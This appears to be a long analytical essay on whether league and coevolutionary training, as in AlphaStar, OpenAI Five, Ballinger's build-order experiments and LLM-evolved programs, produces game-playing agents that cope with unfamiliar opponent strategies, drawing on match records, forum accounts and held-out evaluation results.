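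Removing the human games had the largest effect. An agent trained without them reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A network trained only to imitate people reached 936. Adding reinforcement learning to that network raised the rating to 1,020, adding a penalty for departing from human choices raised it to 1,400, and adding the human strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. These runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what each agent processed in the full 44 days, so they don't prove that a longer run from scratch would also fail.

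Orthonormal's second claim was that counters arise only through turnover in the population, but these results contradict that claim as stated. AlphaStar began with many counters that people had worked out, perhaps by the kind of reasoning that orthonormal says AlphaStar lacks, and training discouraged it from abandoning human habits. Turnover matters more for strategies outside the human data, or for human strategies that the network imitated badly. For those, some agent usually has to learn the attack before others can learn the defence.

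Turnover is also less wasteful than it sounds, because agents learn from more than the final result. During training, a second network estimates the chance of winning from each position, which helps identify the actions that raised or lowered that chance. The network uses both players' observations. When Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% when the network used only the agent's own observations. The agents do not use this network in real matches, so it isn't a form of planning.

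### A test with separate opponents

DeepMind also tested the main agents against opponents from outside the league. These "validation" agents followed 17 strategies that the researchers had selected as interesting, such as a rush with Photon Cannons or early flying units. They trained without exploiters. A main agent counted as beating a strategy if it won more than 80 of 160 games, and the share of strategies beaten rose steadily over the 44 days. (The caption of the published graph says that the validation agents did the beating, but the label on its axis and the main text both say the opposite.)

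Vinyals and colleagues take this as evidence that league training is robust to unseen strategies. But the validation agents followed human strategies, and the main agents had learned from human games and received human strategies to follow during training. The main agents had never met these particular opponents, but they had probably met similar play. The result is evidence that the league improved AlphaStar's coverage of known strategies, but much weaker evidence that AlphaStar can handle strategies absent from both the human games and the league. The threshold is also low, since an agent could lose almost half its games to a cannon rush and still receive credit for beating it.

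### Decisions that league games never reach

Even if the league has found a good response to an attack, the agents might lose it once nobody uses the attack. Game theorists have studied a similar problem in biological evolution. In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, Hart (1999) considers games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. A separate population makes each decision. Selection spreads the actions that earn higher payoffs within a population, while mutation occasionally introduces others at random.

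His simplest example has two decisions. The first player can stop, which gives the first player 1 and the second 2, or continue. If the first player continues, the second can cooperate, which gives them 2 and 1, or punish, which gives both 0. Someone who reasons backwards would see that the second player does better by cooperating, so the first should continue. But suppose that everyone in the first population stops and everyone in the second would punish. The second population never gets to move, so an individual who would cooperate gets the same payoff as one who would punish. Selection therefore favors neither, and the second population drifts at random.

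In this game, drift eventually solves the problem by producing a second population in which more than half would cooperate. Continuing then gives the first population a higher payoff, and selection begins to act on both populations. In another of Hart's examples, drift can do damage. Good play never reaches two later decisions, and both populations can drift into bad responses there that support each other. If play then reaches those decisions, selection may keep the players in the wrong equilibrium for a long time.

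The parallel in StarCraft would be an agent's response to a Dark Shrine in a league where no agent builds one any more. An agent that had forgotten to build detectors would win just as often, so training on its results would not restore the habit. Reinhard Selten, the economist who introduced the idea of checking play at unreached decisions, proposed a remedy in *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983). His definition of stability assumes that players make occasional mistakes, so every decision comes up now and then. AlphaStar's league does something similar by bringing back old opponents and giving agents human build orders. If a main agent forgets how to beat an old player, its win rate against that player falls and the league schedules more games between them. This works only for strategies that the league has stored or can prompt an agent to play.

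Hart's main result is more favourable to evolution. As mutations become rarer and populations grow large enough, most individuals come to choose what backward reasoning would recommend, even at decisions that play doesn't normally reach. Blind selection can therefore lead to the same choices as foresight, as orthonormal had conceded. The theorem doesn't show that this happened in AlphaStar, because it assumes that nothing is hidden and that each decision has its own large population. AlphaStar had one main network per race, whose parameters affect all its decisions, so training on one situation can improve or worsen its response to another that never arises.

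### How much training would it take?

Orthonormal's third claim, that a league could not feasibly explore as widely as humans do, depends on how quickly the possible lines of play multiply. A game with six strategic decisions and five options at each has 5^6 = 15,625 possible lines of play. With ten decisions there are about 9.8 million, and with twelve about 244 million.

In AlphaStar's training, each learning agent had 16,000 games running at once. If these ran without interruption at normal speed and lasted ten minutes each, the agent would have played about 100 million games in 44 days. That is enough to try every line of the six-decision game over 6,000 times and every line of the ten-decision game about ten times. In the twelve-decision game, most lines would never come up. A hundred times as much computing would extend the search by only about three decisions.

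Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that double oracle can be this slow even when the answer is simple. In one of their games, both players name a number and the higher one wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed, which a person could work out almost at once. But the best response to 5 is 6, since any larger number wins only one point, and the best response to 6 is 7. Because double oracle doesn't look ahead, it goes up one number at a time. With 20-digit binary numbers, it has over a million to climb through before it reaches the equilibrium.

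According to the same paper, such cases seem to be unusual. Double oracle tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games with too many strategies to list. Many strategies are poor, and a player doesn't need a separate answer to each of them. In the four-strategy game, the search could finish without considering the economy strategy.

Neural networks further reduce how much has to be learned, because what a policy learns in one situation can carry over to others. Lanctot and colleagues use them in PSRO for this reason. If the right response in the six-decision game depended only on which of five things the opponent had just done, the network would have 6 × 5 = 30 responses to learn instead of 15,625 lines. In real StarCraft, the right response also depends on both players' earlier choices, the map and the time. Still, an early attack with eight soldiers resembles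 one with ten, so a network that can stop the first will probably do reasonably well against the second.

Counting lines therefore overstates how much exploration is needed, perhaps by a very large factor. The count also doesn't measure how well a network will handle a strategy unlike anything in its training, such as the first tower attack it sees. The third claim is plausible for an agent that learns StarCraft from nothing, and DeepMind's remark about prior knowledge is consistent with this. But AlphaStar's league began with nearly a million human games, so it mainly had to find good strategies that people hadn't tried or that the network had failed to imitate well.

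### How a weakness in one race can spread

In a league, an agent's weakness can become its opponents' weakness too. According to DeepMind, an agent can come to neglect a valid strategy because others are easier to improve. It practices those more, so the neglected strategy falls behind, looks worse by comparison, and gets even less practice. This could be how AlphaStar's Zerg agents came to rely on early attacks, which, in orthonormal's account, left the Terran and Protoss agents without late-game practice.

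The league should correct a gap like this on its own. If Terran and Protoss handle the late game badly, a Zerg exploiter that plays for the late game will win, and the league will save a copy of it. But the exploiter must first learn to play the late game competently. It uses the same kind of network as the main agent and starts from the same imitation of human play, so if scouting and reacting are hard for that kind of agent to learn, the exploiter will struggle with them too, and the gap may remain. The human strategy summaries record what players built over a whole game, so they probably ensured that Terran and Protoss faced some late-game Zerg units, but they could not ensure that the Zerg agent used those units well.

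The final results reported by Vinyals and colleagues give little support to the claim that AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents did worse against human Zerg players than against the other races. Protoss won 10 of 12 games against Zerg (a rating of 6,297), 11 of 14 against Protoss (6,196), and all four against Terran. Terran won 10 of 15 games against Zerg (5,971), 4 of 8 against Protoss (5,991), and 4 of 7 against Terran (6,209). Only the Terran agent's ratings fit the claim, and a single game could change their order. AlphaStar's Zerg agent had the lowest overall rating of the three, which fits the idea that its own play was limited. The ratings don't show how many of the human Zerg players reached the late game, where the missing practice would have mattered most.

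## How human players beat AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

A human opponent can use a strategy that a league never produced, and can also search for one that works. DeepMind tested AlphaStar against invited professionals and anonymous players on the official ranking ladder, and at BlizzCon, the annual convention of StarCraft's maker, Blizzard. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, played thousands of human teams over a long weekend in April 2019. Both programs won most of their games, but their losses are more informative about adaptation. However, much of what people believe about these games comes from commentators and forum posts.

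### MaNa's win in January 2019

In December 2018 AlphaStar won its first ten games against professionals, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. AlphaStar could then play only Protoss against Protoss. TLO specialized in Zerg and played Protoss as his second race, but MaNa was among the strongest Protoss players in the world. During the broadcast MaNa played one more game live against a new version of AlphaStar and won.

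Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes how MaNa slowed the growth of AlphaStar's economy by repeatedly luring its army back. AlphaStar kept making the same mistake until MaNa overran its base. Synced mentions only his Stalkers, which are ground troops. Players on the Team Liquid forum, in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), wrote about raids with a Warp Prism, a flying transport that can drop soldiers into an enemy base and pick them up again. One of them reported that MaNa had said in a video that dropping Immortals, a heavy ground unit, did not win him the game. The accounts agree that AlphaStar kept responding in the same way, but not on how much the drops mattered.

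One poster complained that AlphaStar had never learned to react consistently to an opponent, citing the Warp Prism raids. Another replied that it had reacted "perfectly consistently, which was exactly the problem". The second description is better. AlphaStar adapted within the game by changing what it was doing in response to the raids. But it repeated the same response even when it kept failing, and MaNa could trigger that response whenever he liked.

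Rick Korzekwa examined the replays for the research group AI Impacts. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the loss:

- The live version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while the December agents saw everything visible to their units at once.
- It had trained for less time. DeepMind gave it seven days, half the length of the December league, and GamesBeat's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* put its experience at about 20 years of play instead of 200.
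- All the agents may have had easily exploitable flaws, and MaNa had finally worked out how to use one.

Korzekwa suspects the first two mattered most. The live agent seemed less willing to split its army and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect if it struggled with the camera. It had also trained only as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

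DeepMind's January announcement gives some reason to doubt the camera explanation. The camera version was rated above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, almost level with a version that didn't need a camera. But a high rating against other agents would not reveal a weakness to raids if those agents seldom raided. Korzekwa points out that without seeing the training games, it is hard to know whether any agent in the league had learned MaNa's tactics.

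A flaw of this kind could easily have gone unnoticed in the December games because DeepMind used a different agent for each game. The two professionals met 11 agents in 11 games, so if MaNa had found a weakness in one, he would not have had a second game against that agent to exploit it.

Speed could also have compensated for poor decisions. Korzekwa found that in its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar's peak speed in combat was never much below 500 actions a minute, averaged over five seconds, and every action was precise. Professionals usually peaked between 200 and 350 in combat, and he found no clear case of a person exceeding 450. On the forum, a poster called MadMod listed mistakes that seemed inconsistent with such strong results. In one case, AlphaStar had made only one Observer, a flying detector, when three Dark Templar destroyed the building that produces Observers. Even after this attack,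 it neither replaced the building nor made Photon Cannons, which can also detect Dark Templar. This is one viewer's reading of a replay.

### The ladder games of 2019

From July 2019, players on the European server could agree to face AlphaStar in ordinary ranked games, but they weren't told which opponent it was. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, and played all three races. DeepMind tested it after imitation learning alone, midway through league training, and at the end, when it played 30 games with each race. The finished Protoss agent lost five of its 30 games, and the Terran agent lost 12.

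Some losses are to be expected from any player at this level. A LessWrong reader who watched all the Grandmaster-level games calculated that AlphaStar won about 55% of those against Grandmasters. Blizzard's rating model gives the chance that a player rated r beats one rated r_i as approximately

P(win) = Φ((r − r_i) / 568)

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. A player should beat an opponent rated 300 points lower about 70% of the time, and so lose three games in ten. One loss to a weaker player, however foolish it looks, is therefore poor evidence of a special weakness.

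Vinyals and colleagues checked the finished agents' results against this model. AlphaStar's win rate at each rating gap closely matched the model's predictions, and so did the win rates of human players rated above 6,000. If weaker players had often surprised AlphaStar with strategies it couldn't handle, it should have lost to them more often than the model predicted. With only 90 games, the check could have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that AlphaStar was not much more fragile than a person of the same rating against opponents who had not prepared for it.

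The replays show mistakes that strong human players rarely make. Before DeepMind published its own collection, players began sharing games against opponents they suspected of being AlphaStar. They looked for accounts that never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts for selecting sets of units. According to Korzekwa, these opponents trapped themselves in their own bases with buildings, crowded their armies into dangerous bottlenecks to reach a well-placed enemy unit, and kept using tactics that were not working. One of them lost to the Dutch streamer Lowko after flying workers into his base to fight. But players are more likely to share strange games than dull ones, and some of these games may have come from weaker early versions of AlphaStar.

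Forum users drew harsher conclusions from the replays that DeepMind released. In a Team Liquid thread about AlphaStar (franzji, 2019), a poster called BronzeKnee wrote that it struggled when attacked in several places and would repeatedly walk into the same trap. BronzeKnee cited the longest Terran game against Zerg as an example, so readers could check this claim. BronzeKnee also "guarantees" being able to crush AlphaStar with an early trick attack, but this is only a boast.

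#### The Cannon Rush

In a Cannon Rush, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons beside the enemy base and extends them towards it. Huang and colleagues, who built AlphaStar's successor ROA-Star, described AlphaStar as fragile to this attack, based on DeepMind's replays. Vinyals and colleagues do not report any losses to it or a loss rate. They break results down by the opponent's race, not strategy, and mention the Cannon Rush as one of the 17 strategies they used to test the main agents. The claim that AlphaStar lost to Cannon Rushes is therefore based on people's readings of the replays.

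The Cannon Rush is also a doubtful example of an unfamiliar strategy, because the ladder agents had probably met it or something close to it. Like the other test strategies, it came from human play, which AlphaStar had learned to imitate. It was also popular for a while in the league that produced the December agents. However, the ladder agents could not have inherited any defence from that league, because DeepMind started the final league from agents that had only imitated people.

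If so, a loss to a Cannon Rush needs another explanation. AlphaStar might have met the attack too rarely to learn a reliable defence, or learned one and later forgotten it. It might also have detected the cannons too late. AlphaStar set the time of its next observation in advance, with an average gap of 370 milliseconds but sometimes several seconds, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this could delay its reaction to unexpected events. A delay of a few seconds would matter most during an early attack, but it could hardly explain a failure to look around the base at all.

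#### Maps and action limits

Blizzard changed its selection of maps a few weeks before the ladder test, but DeepMind let AlphaStar play only on the four it had already trained on, so unfamiliar maps cannot explain its losses there. The January game also used a familiar map, so neither test showed how well AlphaStar's strategies would carry over to a new one.

The action limits probably made AlphaStar weaker in fights, but they don't explain poor strategy very well. In shorter training runs, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents did worse when the limit was much lower, as expected, but also when it was higher. They suggest that a faster agent may spend its training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. The camera is a more likely cause of some losses. When TLO, who had by then joined the project, attacked in several places, he said AlphaStar did not always notice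 everything at once, which is also difficult for a strong human player.

#### What the ladder could not show

Battle.net matched AlphaStar with opponents who generally didn't know what they were playing and had little chance to prepare. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They stopped the midway test early, while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had identified it after 50 games. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify.

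These precautions make sense for estimating AlphaStar's strength against the ordinary range of opponents, but Orthonormal's argument is about what happens when somebody finds a strategy that AlphaStar can't counter. A person who found one on the ladder would win a single game and then probably meet someone else. The professionals who later played 20 games each against ROA-Star had the chance to reuse a winning strategy against the same opponent.

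### Did AlphaStar scout?

Orthonormal wrote in a post that AlphaStar was poor at decisions of the form "if I scout this, I do that". A commenter agreed, and said that AlphaStar checked which enemy units were coming and sent suitable defenders, but never looked for the buildings that would reveal the opponent's plan earlier.

About an hour later, Vinyals and TLO showed replays on the *Pylon Show*, a StarCraft talk show, that contradicted the claim that AlphaStar ignored buildings. In one, AlphaStar went to check for a Lair, a building that gives Zerg players access to more advanced units. In others, it tried unsuccessfully to hide a Dark Shrine. The commenter then withdrew the claim, but also reported that, according to the two guests, AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other things, and that this had held back some of its strategies. Vinyals and TLO had worked on AlphaStar and had little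 reason to invent a weakness, so their account is better evidence than a spectator's impression.

A few selected examples show that AlphaStar sometimes looked at buildings, but not how often or whether it then chose a better plan. Another commenter suspected that it did not know what to do with the information. One could test this with the released replays by comparing what AlphaStar built next in similar games where it did and didn't see a particular building. If it built the same things either way, the scouting would have made no difference to its plan.

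MadMod suggested that scouting sets a player back at first and helps only if the player reacts well to what the scout finds. This could explain why an agent might learn to scout badly. An agent that cannot yet react gains nothing by scouting, so training discourages scouting. But without scouting, the agent has few chances to learn how to react. Learning to use aircraft poses a similar problem, which DeepMind addressed by training its agents on human games.

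AlphaStar may have partly made up for this by preparing for the same dangers in every game. It often built more workers than professionals do, and some players thought this was to absorb losses from early raids. GamesBeat quotes Vinyals as saying that the habit might challenge the accepted wisdom among top players. It apparently did not catch on, as a LessWrong commenter wrote at the end of 2020 that nobody had copied it as a protection against raids in about 1,000 games of the GSL, a leading professional league. A player who scouts well can skip the extra workers when no raid is coming. AlphaStar may have needed them more, so the professionals' choice does not prove that building them was a mistake for AlphaStar.

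### Serral and the streamer at BlizzCon

In November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon could play openly against AlphaStar. *Take That, Humans!*, a news item about the event, describes people standing in line "to get walloped". The best-known challenger was Serral, a Zerg player and the 2018 world champion. He lost four games and won one.

Orthonormal described the five games in an update to the original post. AlphaStar won all three of its games as Protoss through a strong economy and excellent control, particularly of Disruptors, units whose explosive shots need careful steering. But it left gaps between its buildings through which Serral's soldiers could reach its workers. In one of these games, it built the wrong units, lost a whole army, and barely won with a final attack. It narrowly won its one game as Zerg with a polished early attack, which orthonormal thought Serral could have stopped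 by playing more safely. A poster in the Team Liquid thread called the series Zerg against Zerg, but another pointed out that Protoss appeared in the footage, which fits orthonormal's account better.

Serral's win was against AlphaStar's Terran. AlphaStar again failed to close off its bases with buildings, and it made only units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and destroyed AlphaStar's armies with more powerful units. AlphaStar kept rebuilding the same units until it lost.

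Orthonormal attributed this to the lack of late-game practice against Zerg described in the original post, an explanation that fits the game well. Poor scouting could explain why AlphaStar was unprepared for the first late-game army, but not the choices it made after it had seen that army. It either lacked a suitable counter or did not switch to one it had. The open bases may have made the defeat quicker, but AlphaStar won Protoss games with similarly open bases, so bad building placement alone is a weaker explanation.

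The score is less informative than how the games were played, because a given player would win 4–1 or better against an equally strong opponent about 19% of the time. According to the Team Liquid thread, Serral also had to play without his own equipment or his usual keyboard settings. But he knew that he was facing AlphaStar, which ladder players usually did not.

A commenter under orthonormal's post mentioned a streamer who beat AlphaStar seven games to three at the same event, also without warming up or using his own setup. The commenter thought the streamer had mostly figured out how AlphaStar played by the end, and predicted that he would win over 90% of another hundred games. But an evenly matched player would win at least seven games in ten about 17% of the time.

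The streamer may have been better than Serral, a world champion, at beating AlphaStar, perhaps because he had more games in which to learn its habits, but the results don't establish this. Between them the two men won eight of 15 games. If both had the same chance of winning each game, Serral would still have won no more than one of those eight in about 10% of cases. The order of the streamer's wins would be more useful than the total, because learning should have produced more wins towards the end.

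### OpenAI Five and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on its team. Unlike AlphaStar, it learned without imitating human games.

OpenAI Five's early losses came when it could not choose its own heroes. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against a strong team but lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately given it a bad selection of heroes (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost two games to top players at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, using heroes chosen by a third party. *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Unfamiliar combinations of heroes could have contributed to all three losses, but the opponents at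 the tournament were also much stronger than the earlier team, so the results don't separate the two causes.

By April 2019 OpenAI Five had improved enough to beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then invited the public to play it from 18 to 21 April in an event called Arena. OpenAI said it knew clever strategies could exploit its earlier program for one-on-one Dota, and it hoped the community would help find out whether the same was true of OpenAI Five.

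OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, according to Packt Hub. Excluding these leaves 4,075 wins and a win rate of 99.0%, although many of the teams that left were presumably losing.

Four teams were responsible for at least 19 of OpenAI Five's 42 losses. One team won ten games, and Engadget reports that three others each won three in a row. (WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that 42 teams won, but 42 seems to be the number of games, not teams.) Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, in 45 minutes. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* mentions allegations that human players cheated during the event,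 so individual results should be treated with some caution.

According to ONE Esports, the team's ten wins came in a row, and it used split-pushing in all of them. Players who split-push avoid a single large battle and attack along separate routes, so the defenders have to decide where to go. Like MaNa's raids on AlphaStar, this benefits the attacker if the defender keeps sending too many units to the wrong place. Some people who followed the 2018 games also thought that OpenAI Five played badly in slow games and when it fell behind. Such a weakness would help a team that avoided early battles, but this was only an impression of an older version of the program.

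The ten-game winning streak is unlikely to have been luck. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, and hardly any team won close to half its games. The ten-win team may have been exceptionally skilled, but it relied on one method, which suggests that it had found something OpenAI Five could not counter. Dota 2 matches use one standard map, so the streak was not due to an unfamiliar map.

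OpenAI had also switched off the program's learning for the event. According to WIN.gg, every team faced the same version, and teams repeated whatever had worked before. This made Arena a better test of exploitability than the StarCraft ladder, where DeepMind tried to hide AlphaStar's identity and opponents seldom knew they were facing it. The test was still incomplete, because the rules allowed only a limited set of heroes and so excluded many strategies. Within those limits, OpenAI Five beat nearly everyone but lost ten games in a row to one team that had found an effective strategy.

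## Experiments with opponents held out of training

A person who beats an agent may have found a strategy it can't counter or may just be the better player, and a few matches are seldom enough to tell which. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing agents against opponents kept out of training. In such experiments, some agents that trained against an evolving population did well against unfamiliar opponents, while others became good mainly at beating their training partners.

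### What a held-out test needs

Researchers have to keep test opponents out of every decision about the agent. If they save many versions of an agent and keep the one that does best against the test opponents, those opponents have influenced training, even though the agent never learned from playing them.

The test opponents should also differ from the training opponents in ways that call for different counters. AlphaStar's validation agents were new to the league, but they followed the kind of human strategy that AlphaStar had learned to imitate. One way to check is to try the counters that work against the training opponents on the new ones. If they still work, the test provides little evidence of how the agent copes with unfamiliar play.

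A win rate against unseen opponents is hard to interpret without the win rate against training opponents. Suppose two agents each win 40% of their games against unseen opponents, but one wins 80% against its training opponents and the other wins 45%. The first agent has specialized, while the second is weak against both groups. The unseen opponents might also be stronger players, which would produce a gap without any specialization. Researchers can allow for this by testing several agents against the same two groups, or by training another agent with the groups swapped.

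Researchers should also report the lowest win rate, since a good average can hide an opponent that the agent almost never beats, as it did for the copy of AlphaStar that Huang and colleagues trained. Chance affects the lowest win rate more than the average. If an agent's true win rate is 60% against each of ten opponents, and it plays 20 games against each, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 43%. Researchers should therefore retest the agent against its apparent worst opponent before drawing conclusions.

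Even a well-designed test with held-out opponents covers only the opponents its designers thought to include. Those opponents don't search for the agent's weaknesses, as a challenger trained against a frozen copy of the agent would.

### Build orders evolved in 2014

In *Coevolutionary Approaches to Generating Robust Build-Orders for Real-Time Strategy Games*, Ballinger (2014) compared several ways of evolving build orders for WaterCraft, an RTS game he had helped create for research. Each build order was a fixed list of actions, encoded in three bits per action, such as building a worker, building a soldier or attacking.

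Ballinger's genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 build orders, combined pairs of them, occasionally flipped a digit, and retained the better half of the parents and offspring. It scored them in games against three build orders that he had designed by hand. The coevolutionary algorithm worked the same way except that its eight opponents changed every generation. It chose four from the previous generation to pose different challenges and drew four at random from a "hall of fame" of past winners.

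Both algorithms gave extra credit for beating opponents that few others could beat. The score of build order i was

f_i = Σ_j F_ij / L_j

where the sum covers the opponents that i defeated, F_ij is i's result against opponent j, and L_j is the number of build orders in the population that defeated j. If 20 members of the population beat one opponent and only two beat another, an equally good result against the second is worth ten times as much. This helps preserve specialists whose methods might be useful to later generations.

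With lists of five actions, Ballinger could test all 32,768 possibilities against the three hand-made opponents. About 80% lost to all three, only 0.1% beat two, and none beat all three. The genetic algorithm found the best lists in all ten runs. Coevolved lists beat or tied the hand-made opponents only about 20% of the time, but they beat or tied the lists found by the other search methods about 80% of the time. The hand-made opponents had an advantage because their build orders were longer than five actions.

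Ballinger then allowed 13 actions, the length of the longest hand-made build order, and played the best results against each other:

| | Wins against the 3 hand-made orders | Wins against the other method's best | Wins against 10 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| genetic algorithm's best order | 3 | 0 of 3 | 8 |
| three best coevolved orders, on average | 2 | 1 of 1 | 10 |

The genetic algorithm beat all the hand-made orders it had trained against, but lost to all three coevolved orders, which it had not trained against. The coevolved orders had not trained against the hand-made ones either, yet they beat two of the three on average. One would expect this pattern if fixed opponents produce specialists and changing opponents produce more general strength. The comparison is small, though, and Ballinger chose the three coevolved orders because they beat many different opponents.

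#### A person against the evolved orders

Ballinger, an experienced RTS player, then played against the evolved build orders himself. When he limited himself to 13 actions of the kinds the build orders could use, he never beat the coevolved ones. Without the 13-action limit, he learned to beat them, but he needed at least 25 actions.

Finally, he allowed himself moves that the build orders could not express, such as sending his workers to attack the enemy base alongside his soldiers, and winning became much easier. No evolved build order could make this attack, so the population had never needed a defence against it. The attack corresponds to the hidden towers in the earlier four-strategy example, but in a real game. However, only one person tried it, and he had designed the experiment.

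Ballinger also recorded two of his own winning build orders and used them in training. The easier one built two Marines, which are basic soldiers, attacked, and repeated this six times. The harder one built nine workers, then a large mixed army. A genetic algorithm that trained against only these two learned to beat the easy one but never reliably beat the hard one. Coevolution, which trained against both as part of a wider set of opponents, usually found a build order that beat the hard one within ten generations. Ballinger thinks the varied opponents made the difficulty increase gradually and kept the population from settling too early on beating the easy one. Both human build orders were training opponents, so this result does not test performance against unfamiliar ones.

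#### Test orders that training never used

For a separate test, Ballinger set aside five build orders from his earlier work, some designed by hand and some coevolved. The best coevolved orders beat more of these five as evolution proceeded over 50 generations. This is better evidence of generality, but the five came from the same sources as build orders he added to some training runs, so they may have been somewhat familiar.

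His experiments also show why it is hard to measure how different two strategies are. He used the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of digits differ. Two of his training orders differed at 32 of 39 positions, close to the maximum, but a player might well call them the same plan with different units. One built two workers and ten Marines and then attacked, and the other did the same with ten Vultures, a kind of light vehicle, instead of the Marines. Conversely, moving a single attack command changes few digits but could turn a defensive plan into an early attack.

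In his last experiments, Ballinger used a faster simulator and let build orders contain loops and branches that depended on whether the player had fewer than seven units or at least seven. With both conditions, evolved orders won battles about 20 seconds sooner than those without loops or branches, although they took more than 50 generations to catch up. With only the fewer-than-seven condition, they were about ten seconds slower. Because the conditions referred to the player's own units, they let build orders keep producing soldiers but not respond to the enemy.

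### Programs that language models rewrite

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, also added past winners to the opponents, but evolved whole programs. Each strategy was a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines for playing capture the flag between two teams of three agents on simulated water. A large language model received a program and its results against each opponent, then wrote a complete new version. The system, FAMOU, repeated this for 400 iterations.

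FAMOU adds three things to the basic procedure. It puts each new champion into the pool of training opponents. It checks promising programs over 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games barely predicted the results of longer tests. When a champion has a persistent weakness, FAMOU doubles the weight of that champion's worst opponent. If five opponents each count for 20% of the score, the hardest one rises to 40% and the others fall to 15% each.

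Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two systems that also evolve programs with language models but keep the training opponents fixed. They ran each system three times with each of two language models. The five seen opponents were the game's built-in "hard" player and the four handwritten programs from which evolution started. Another five handwritten programs served only for testing. The win rates were as follows, with some of the seen rates calculated from the published overall and unseen averages:

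| System and language model | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| FAMOU, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| OpenEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

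The DeepSeek results for FAMOU and ShinkaEvolve make the clearest comparison. ShinkaEvolve's programs did slightly better than FAMOU's against the opponents they had trained with, but won barely a third of their games against new opponents, while FAMOU's won well over half. Both systems faced the same new opponents, so differences in opponent difficulty can't explain the gap.

With Gemini, the gap alone is misleading. FAMOU had the largest gap of the three systems, but it also won far more games against unseen opponents than the other two. OpenEvolve's gap was small because it did poorly against all opponents. Li and colleagues write that it does not overfit because it "never learns strong strategies".

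The best programs from all six combinations also played each other, with 20 games for each pairing in each direction and 1,800 games in total. FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, 69.8%. The ranking against the ten benchmark opponents did not predict every result between the programs. OpenEvolve with DeepSeek beat ShinkaEvolve head to head, although ShinkaEvolve had done better against the benchmark opponents.

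The worst-case results are less impressive than the averages. FAMOU with DeepSeek won more than 70% of its games against eight of the ten benchmark opponents. Since its average over all ten was 68%, it must have averaged less than 60% against the other two.

#### Was coevolution responsible?

FAMOU's better results could have come from measuring its programs more carefully rather than from playing new opponents. Li and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured a combined score, weighted 70% on win rate and 30% on winning margin. The full system scored 0.521, compared with 0.450 without coevolution, 0.424 without the extra weight on hard opponents, and 0.385 without the longer tests, the largest drop.

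Li and colleagues ran each reduced version only once and call the results suggestive. The loss from removing coevolution, 0.071, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the full system, 0.108. The combined score also mixes seen and unseen opponents. These results are compatible with a benefit from coevolution, but they support careful testing more strongly. The main comparison was also unequal, because FAMOU used more computing per iteration than the other systems.

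A program evolved with FAMOU took first place in the hardware round-robin and third in the simulated part of a 2026 competition at the AAMAS conference. These placings suggest that it could also play well against opponents other than the ten in the benchmark, but they do not show how it fared against any unusual strategy.

The language models also added ideas that were not in the starting programs, including a routine that simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 possible headings. Orthonormal's second claim was that counters arise only when some agents replace others. Here, selection still determined which programs survived, but a language model could read about a weakness and directly write a possible fix.

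### Self-play in Minecraft

Coevolution can also make an agent worse against opponents it didn't train against. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested TactiCrafter, a system that uses the language model GPT-4o to control teams of two in Minecraft. Between games, TactiCrafter updates a written set of tactics, a list of causes and effects in the game, and a description of what the opponents seem to be doing, while the language model itself stays the same.

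The researchers used two competitive scenarios, each lasting two minutes. In Mushroom War, teams earn points by harvesting mushrooms in their own area and have to keep clearing slime blocks so that the mushrooms regrow. In Dash & Dine, teams grow ingredients, prepare food and deliver it for points. Teams can sabotage each other in both, but Dash & Dine has more crops and recipes, and a rival may destroy the crop that a team's plan depends on.

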